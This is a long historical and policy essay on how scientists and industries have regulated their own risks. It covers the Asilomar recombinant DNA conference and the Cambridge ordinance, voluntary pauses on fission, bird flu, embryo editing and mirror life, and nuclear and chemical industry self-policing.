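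The San Francisco breach began in January 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), started cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH had "approved" the plasmid but not yet "certified" it, and experiments required certification. Ullrich thought it had been cleared. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

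Research therefore resumed safely, but this is little evidence that the safeguards worked. The UCSF breach harmed nobody because the organism was harmless, and the NIH did not discover the breach by checking.

### The subjects the organisers left out

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss human genetic engineering or weapons. He said questions about engineering people were full of values and political motives that would confuse the technical discussion.

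Many people outside the conference had wanted that discussion. Shortly before the conference began, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists themselves had urged the public to debate the ethics of genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes how, after Asilomar, attention moved from the morality of altering human nature to the danger of escaping microbes and how to regulate it.

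The choice of participants kept the subject narrow too. Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five non-scientists invited, apparently not counting the journalists. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had taught Janet Mertz, but did not invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Signer was active in Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists whose Boston chapter wrote to the conference demanding public participation.

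Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses of the technology and its deliberate misuse. In his account, which Grace also cites, one working group disagreed with the recommendations, but the organisers would not publish its views at length. Krimsky suspected they feared that visible disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control.

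Critics have long accused the scientists of regulating themselves so that Congress would not, and some participants said much the same. Alex Capron, a lawyer who attended, told a reporter that the legal experts had warned the scientists that if they did not act, less sympathetic outsiders would (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). Baltimore had told colleagues at MIT the November before the conference that they were "stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest".

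More recent critics object to Asilomar mainly as a model for other technologies. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. In the abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he concedes that this may win public acquiescence for a while but says it has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and democracy, made a related case with Hurlbut and another colleague in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that technologies "govern lives as surely as law does". If so, the public should help decide what a technology is for, and experts who ask only whether it is safe leave that question out.

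Berg told Grace that the agenda was narrow because the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and because they thought it better to deal with the immediate hazard than to take on every ethical dilemma that future medical uses might raise. He and Baltimore believe the conference worked because it kept to scientific questions. They think a similar process for stem cell research failed because people disagreed about morality rather than facts. Berg also thinks that letting in so many journalists kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting, and that the scientists' openness earned them public trust.

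These are good reasons for limiting a four-day meeting to a few subjects. Agreement on containment would have been harder to reach if the participants had also been arguing about eugenics. Weapons did receive some attention, since one working group's paper recommended a treaty against military uses. But the researchers at Asilomar themselves decided how much risk a neighbourhood should bear for the sake of research, which, like eugenics, is not a technical question.

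### Cambridge asks for a say

Sixteen months after Asilomar, people who lived near the laboratories began to object. Harvard planned to convert rooms in its biology building, in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a P3 laboratory. Some of its biologists opposed the plan, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

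The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, it halted all recombinant DNA work in the city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the halt lasted three months, while *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) reports six. The council also appointed a Cambridge Experimental Review Board of nine residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. The board spent five months questioning scientists on both sides.

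In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead. The council then passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding in Cambridge, banned P4 work, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' biohazard committees. Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed.

The review board is the best evidence on whether ordinary people could have taken part sooner. Scientists had feared that Vellucci would ban the research outright. Instead, residents with no stake in it listened to the experts for five months and reached nearly the same conclusion, adding a few safeguards. The delay was inconvenient but not ruinous. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their new laboratory was ready, and by then the NIH had relaxed its rules so much that they never needed the laboratory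 for P3 work.

Leber warns that later writers have turned the Cambridge episode into a myth of popular revolt, partly because an MIT archive documented it so thoroughly and partly because Krimsky was a member of the board and one of its first historians. The ordinance mostly copied the NIH's rules. The board also declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it said were outside its task. So the citizens judged the laboratory hazard for themselves but did not take up the larger subjects that Baltimore had excluded.

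### Congress and the first companies

The Cambridge dispute encouraged Senator Edward Kennedy to take up the issue in Washington. Between 1976 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research and passed none. Cohen and other scientists campaigned against legislation. Berg believes that enthusiasm for a ban faded once people saw that the technology could make money. The evidence of danger was also getting weaker, so Congress may have been right not to act. But without a law, companies remained outside the federal rules just as they were starting to use the technology.

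Commercial interests were already present when the biologists called for their moratorium. Yi shows that Cohen submitted the paperwork for Stanford's patent in June 1974, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he signed. John Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the key experiments, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg knew about the patent and worried that publicity would distract from the safety discussions. When Helling asked about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it, and most other participants did not know it existed. Cohen said that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to the university rather than private business.

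The US patent office accepted most of the claims in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, about a month after the conference. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make medicines with the technique. Its first major target was human insulin.

The NIH rules affected the race for insulin even though they did not bind Genentech. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build a synthetic gene. This gene contained no unknown animal or viral DNA, so the NIH's strictest requirements did not apply. In 1978 the company put it into bacteria, and the drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. One of Genentech's rivals, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, had to take his experiments to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down,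 Britain's biological warfare research centre. The rules had favoured a method whose safety was also easier to assess, and Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

Baltimore told Grace that "everyone in the industry" obeyed every recommendation from the NIH's advisory committee. Grace attributes this to social pressure and incentives, and says companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities because they had more money to spend on safety. Stanford also said it would require companies licensing its patent to comply. These explanations are plausible, but no federal inspectors checked compliance, and the claim that it was perfect comes largely from people who were proud of the system. Companies also looked for lenient places to work. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid the protests in Berkeley. Cetus, a Berkeley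 company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them.

### Why Boston's companies came to want rules

Biotechnology companies around Boston found that having no local rules could be worse for them than having strict ones. When Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Scheffler's research in the company's internal documents shows that executives also valued the fact that Cambridge had already fought over and settled its rules, whereas nobody could predict what neighbouring towns would do.

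The Genetics Institute, another company founded by a Harvard biologist, learned this from experience. It first tried Somerville, which had no ordinance. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, and an alderman asked the scientists how they thought his constituents felt about something that had frightened the experts five years earlier. The company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, where residents of Mission Hill, who were already fighting a power plant, pressed for rules of their own. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

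Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to renew its permit every year because it did not want to spend millions on a building that the city could later close. The council settled for an annual inspection and passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The arrangement survived an embarrassing incident in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink and the company's president sampled water from nearby sewers.

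Banks and landlords later began asking companies for proof of their city permit before lending or renting to them. In the early 1990s the industry's association was offering towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 about 90 communities in the region had rules on recombinant DNA.

Scheffler's account usefully corrects the assumption that regulation could only have held the industry back, but it does not prove that the rules created the Boston cluster. Companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT in any case, and California's industry grew quickly in towns that imposed few requirements on it. The Boston companies valued predictability, which they got only after residents had forced a decision on regulation. Vellucci had noticed the tax revenue and came to support the industry too. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, he privately warned its chief executive that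 he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company there.

### The view from 2025

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered about 300 people at Asilomar for a four-day meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that they came from six continents. The organisers deliberately included many younger researchers, and the agenda covered technologies that barely exist yet, such as mirror life.

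Those interviewed thought the original conference would be hard to repeat. John Marken of Caltech pointed out that researchers now design microbes to live outside the laboratory, for example in concrete, where they could repair cracks. Containment, the main idea of 1975, is little help with an organism meant for release. Imperiale told Michigan Public that gathering the experts had been appropriate when very few people could do the work. The tools are now cheap and widespread, he said, and he has come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones to decide how science moves forward.

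## Which later pauses by scientists held, and which broke?

Influenza researchers stopped some of their experiments for a year from January 2012, and there is no known breach. Biologists who once hoped to build mirror-image organisms have given up the idea since 2024. But a Chinese scientist defied a broad consensus against gene-edited babies in 2018. Earlier, in 1939, physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print and failed within weeks. The biologists of 1974 had few competitors, relied mostly on public money and expected a short wait, advantages that scientists in these other cases did not always have.

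### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released neutrons that split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction could power a city or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had thought of chain reactions in 1933 and assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear laboratory in Paris, to warn him about bombs and raise the possibility of not publishing.

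Szilard wanted physicists to continue their fission experiments but withhold the results. His plan was weaker than a moratorium because German physicists could have done the same experiments themselves. It was also hard to organise because any laboratory with uranium and a neutron source could study fission, and several American groups had confirmed the discovery within days of hearing about it. The experiments were cheap, universities and public bodies paid for most of them, and physicists were rewarded mainly for publishing first.

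By March both Joliot's group and physicists at Columbia University, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi, had detected the extra neutrons. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski announced their finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Although Fermi disliked secrecy, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay publication. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an ally of Szilard's, cabled Joliot's group in Paris to propose that everyone submit their papers but delay publication.

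Joliot refused. His group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. This refusal by one leading laboratory was enough to end the plan. The Columbia papers then came out, since there was no longer any point in holding them. A week later, on 22 April, Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons.

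That same week, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of fission, prompted at least partly by the French results. Physicists published almost 100 papers on the subject before the end of the year.

Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper on a new element made from uranium, and British physicists protested that it might help Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, meanwhile persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Scientists complied although no law required it, and the journals recorded when each paper arrived, so those who waited did not lose credit for a discovery.

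Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard had needed every laboratory. Breit's scheme also had to cover only one side in the war. Physicists who had argued about secrecy in peacetime did not want to help Hitler, and Halban and Kowarski had taken their research to Britain when France fell. The American government soon took over the work and made secrecy compulsory.

The secrecy may have slowed the German programme. In 1940 the Columbia physicists withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite the next year and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much difference this made. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that those countries were working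 on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. The NIH had funded both projects. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out details that might help someone copy the work.

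On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They defended the research but said that governments and the public needed time to discuss it. The pause went on for about a year. During that time, the advisory board changed its mind and supported publishing revised papers, which came out in May and June. In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause for countries that had settled their rules, while researchers with American funding waited a little longer for new criteria.

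The pause held for much the same reasons as the 1974 moratorium. Few laboratories had the skills and the high-containment rooms, most relied on public grants, and the leaders of the field had signed. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but anyone who carried on in secret would have had trouble publishing the results and so would have gained little. The pause also disrupted Fouchier and Kawaoka's work less than it might have, because they had already done the experiments that caused the dispute.

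The next pause came from the US government, after federal laboratories admitted to a series of accidents in the summer of 2014, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The halt covered work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It affected 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten.

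The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, and a government panel began privately reviewing such proposals one by one. The public learned only from a journalist, in 2019, that the panel had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The United States has since moved from pausing this research to refusing to fund it. An executive order suspended federal funding in May 2025. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 with a standing ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research".

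The ban covers studies that aim to make a biological agent more dangerous, or have a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals might qualify. A single independent body reviews the doubtful ones and can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared outside the ban. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

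The U.S. government still enforces its policy mainly through funding, as the NIH did in 1976. Universities with federal grants must report dangerous research that others pay for. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, and the government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research would require further legislation.

The ban is planned to start in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Some infectious disease experts quoted there object that it will stop well-regulated research and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording vague. That is a serious weakness because scientists first apply the rule to their own proposals.

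Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of the bird flu experiments, enthusiastically supports the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He doubts that his colleagues would ever have stopped such work themselves. In another essay, he explains that a scientist who objects to a colleague's experiment may later have that colleague review his grant application, and he writes that this results in a "tacit non-aggression pact". The 2012 pause shows that virologists could act together for a while, but they did so only after a public outcry, and they meant to resume.

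### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and their descendants may carry the change. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists adapted CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, as an editing tool. Earlier tools needed a protein designed for every target, as *Trust in Science* explains, but CRISPR needs only a short piece of RNA to guide it. Many more people could therefore try to edit an embryo than could work safely with bird flu.

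Eighteen people met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss the risks. They included Berg and Baltimore, two of the organisers of Asilomar. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* that spring asked scientists not to edit the human germline (the cells that pass on DNA to the next generation) for clinical use. The *Science* paper supported further laboratory research to learn whether the technique was safe.

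Almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington that December. In their closing statement, the organisers called it irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement about the proposed application. They did not say who would decide when society had agreed, and they had no power to penalise anyone who went ahead.

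*Trust in Science* argues that the Asilomar approach could not work for heritable gene editing. Biologists in 1975 could study a possibly dangerous organism in containment and relax the precautions as they learned more. Aircraft makers similarly tested electronic devices on planes without passengers until regulators could lift their ban on using them. But the effects of an edited gene depend on how a whole person develops. Although researchers can learn a lot from cells and animals, at some point they can only test safety by creating a child with the edited gene.

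In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later found that he had raised the money himself and evaded oversight. A journalist discovered the experiment in a clinical trial registry shortly before He was due to speak at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had alerted the public.

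A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. He seems to have expected praise. A clear penalty might have deterred him, but in 2018 there was only a vaguely worded consensus against what he did. Deterring him would also have required someone willing to report him, since a pregnancy with an edited embryo looks like any other.

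The scandal led to more explicit proposals. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR editing, called for a global moratorium in *Nature*. They suggested that countries bar clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. Governments did not adopt the plan as an international agreement, though many already had national bans.

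In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium on editing the human germline. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls for measures including stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

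The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine represents more than 400 members, including many biotechnology companies. These companies work mostly on therapies that edit a patient's own body cells, which do not pass the change on to children, and another scandal would do them more harm than good. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) warned that companies promoting edited babies could undermine public trust in the whole field. Restraint therefore suits the Alliance's companies commercially as well, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

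Other companies have taken the opposite approach. Preventive, a San Francisco startup, has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, citing British and American newspapers, reports that the company has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results before considering a clinical trial.

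Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Tie has called for public funding and a regulatory route to clinical use, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Origin is testing its editing tools on donated embryos, and one donor couple has invested in the company.

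These companies are trying to change the rules. American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial that involves edited embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to produce enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift this ban. The technique has improved, but an article in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which ISCT highlighted in June 2026, reported that a newer form of editing fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

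Critics doubt that preventing inherited disease is the whole market. Most couples at risk can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one, so Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, expects editing to help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". The biologist Fyodor Urnov told NPR that the companies really aim to improve babies, which Tie denies. The law professor R. Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are weakest. A national ban can't prevent clinics from opening abroad, and a company with $30 million can afford to move.

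No further births from edited embryos are publicly known since He's experiment. The consensus has therefore held despite one breach, with the help of national laws and He's prison sentence. Unlike in 2015, it now has well-funded opponents.

### Mirror life

Scientists raised the alarm about mirror life before anyone could create it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it.

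In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they also published a 299-page technical report and said the ability to build one was at least a decade away. Nobody can be sure what a mirror bacterium would do. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, and KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers thought its reversed structure might also make ordinary cells harder to infect.

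Several of the 38 had considered creating a mirror organism a long-term goal of their research until they worked through the dangers. Kate Adamala, whom Mint calls the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a US National Science Foundation grant for work on mirror cells. Their warning was credible partly because they were giving up research they wanted to do.

The scientists have also kept discussing mirror life. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set up for this purpose, held meetings at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and in Manchester. KZ24 reports a further conference at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, and a July strategy from the research organisation RAND for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 gives the scientists some official support by classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous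 gain-of-function research, which bars federal funding for it.

Scientists agree more on the need to prevent mirror life than on how to do it. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and few people want to ban them. But some larger components could help both drug makers and someone trying to build a mirror cell, so scientists have to decide how far the work can safely go.

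Restraint seems most likely to fail in the work leading up to a mirror bacterium. A company would have little reason to build the bacterium itself, but it might profit from each of several steps that made one easier to build. Suppliers could screen orders for mirror-image building blocks, as some already do for synthetic DNA, but scientists would first have to agree on which orders were suspicious.

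As far as anyone knows, the restraint has held to late 2026. The stronger evidence is that scientists changed their research plans and a major funder has ruled out paying for work toward a mirror organism. The absence of such an organism is weak evidence, because nobody could have built one in under two years.

### Five conditions for a pause

In his Mint column, Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, lists five conditions that he thinks made the mirror-life pause possible. He suggests if any had been missing, some scientists might still be trying to build a mirror organism. The table applies his conditions to all four cases.

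| Matthan's condition | Fission secrecy, 1939 | Bird flu pause, 2012 | Heritable editing, from 2015 | Mirror life, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm could not be contained | No; many doubted that a bomb was possible | No; virologists disagreed about the risk | Partly; most agree that it is unsafe, but the harm would pass down families | Nearly all agree |
| No commercial money in the dangerous capability | Mostly; the French group filed patents that May | Mostly | True in 2015, false by 2025 | Yes, though mirror molecules have commercial uses |
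| A community small enough to coordinate | Small, but spread across rival countries | Yes | No | Yes |
| No state competing to get there first | No, with war approaching | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Pioneers willing to give up their own work | Szilard would delay publishing; Joliot would not | Only for a time | Many, for clinical use | Yes |
| **What happened** | Failed within weeks | Held for a year, then ended by agreement | Broken in 2018; no known births since | Held so far |

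Matthan drew the five conditions from mirror life, so it meets them all. The bird flu pause is more informative. Virologists did not agree that the harm would be uncontainable, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had no intention of abandoning their work, yet they stopped for a year. The 1974 moratorium also held, although the scientists who called for it described the risk as only potential and one of them was applying for a patent. A short pause doesn't need all five conditions, probably because people only have to wait rather than give something up.

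Commercial money does not explain the failures well either. The scientists who broke ranks in 1939 and 2018 mainly wanted credit for a discovery. Some gene-editing companies are now pressing for a moratorium, and others for permission to proceed. It seems to matter more whether a company earns its money from the dangerous capability or from a related business that a disaster would damage.

The effect of state rivalry depends on who has to agree. In 1939, the approach of war made it harder for all countries to agree on secrecy, but once the fighting began, the same rivalry helped American physicists work together to keep their research secret. Matthan's condition applies when rivals must all exercise restraint.

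His list also leaves out whether anyone would notice a breach. Joliot's breach was public immediately, but the damage was already done, because publishing was what Szilard wanted to prevent. He Jiankui's stayed hidden from the public until after the twins were born. The influenza pause had a better safeguard, because the researchers depended on grants and publications and could not have made much use of a secret result.

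Four cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers at most four. The conditions also tend to occur together. A small field with no product attracts little investment, for example, so it is hard to tell whether its size or its lack of investors made a pause easier. Historians tend to record the pauses that became famous, and may miss scientists who quietly dropped an experiment or whose appeals nobody answered.

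The bird flu pause shows that not every pause needs all five conditions. Showing that the five together are enough would take more than one case, and mirror life is the only case here that meets them all. Its pause won't really be tested until someone can build a mirror organism.

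## How well have industries policed their own risks?

American nuclear operators have policed one another since 1979 with apparent success, backed by a government regulator that could close their plants. American chemical companies started a similar programme in 1989, but without inspections or penalties, and its members cut toxic emissions no faster than other companies. Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers voluntarily since 2009, and many now want a law that forces their competitors to do the same.

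### How nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every American company that ran a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued no new operating licences for most of a year and ordered expensive changes throughout the industry. That December the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

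INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities and spends around two weeks watching control-room shifts, maintenance and training. It compares what it sees with INPO's own standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. The plant's managers then get a confidential report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

The utilities' chief executives meet privately once a year, and INPO's president goes through each plant's rating. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to hear the rating in front of peers whose businesses that plant endangers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success more to the executives' involvement and highly critical private reviews than to penalties or public embarrassment. The executives also control INPO. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief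 executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

A bad rating can also raise a utility's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own and that requires its members to belong to INPO. Because members pay for one another's accidents, they have a further reason to worry about a badly run plant in another state.

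INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but the NRC can. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure was effective only after the NRC had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then told the utility that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive and the president both soon left.

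In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees called INPO a surprising success. He argued that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so the good operators had reason to spend money and effort improving the bad ones. They could also share knowledge fairly freely, because most utilities had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. Rees did not think fear of an accident was enough by itself. In his account, INPO also relied on the threat of intervention by the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

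### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer, and no American power reactor has melted down since the accident. Jeff Place, an executive at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

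INPO's contribution is hard to measure. Every American operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years. Running time is also a better measure of reliability than of safety, and operators have a financial reason to increase it. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that when states deregulated electricity and larger companies bought reactors, performance rose by about 10 per cent, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service.

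The best evidence against INPO comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. In a report on the case, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, told the NRC to deal with the problems more aggressively. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing reprints that report and INPO's principles for a strong safety culture.

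Outsiders can't easily check INPO's performance because its reports are secret. An environmental group sued to obtain copies that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy probably makes managers more honest with inspectors, but it also means the public has to trust INPO and the NRC, which work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, and INPO wrote the section on the industry's own safety work. If the NRC came to rely on INPO's judgement, bad operators would have less reason to fear the NRC.

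The model has also been weaker abroad. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators around the world formed an association to review one another's plants. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member, but the plant's defences against a tsunami were still inadequate in 2011. Japan lacked a credible regulator to back up peer review. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had become too close to the companies it supervised.

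### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The chemical industry faced a crisis like the nuclear industry's after Three Mile Island when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Industry polls showed that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, observed that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

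The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code set out more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Companies had to work on reducing waste, for instance, but chose their own targets. They also graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, which by 2000 had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly a legal problem, since antitrust rules often limit how competitors can penalize one another.

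King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 of these companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that a company must report to the government. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type, even in a fairly clean part of the industry. Finally, they combined each company's plant scores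 into one score and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time. However, few companies joined or left, so that method had few changes in membership to analyse. The cautious conclusion is that membership brought no measurable benefit.

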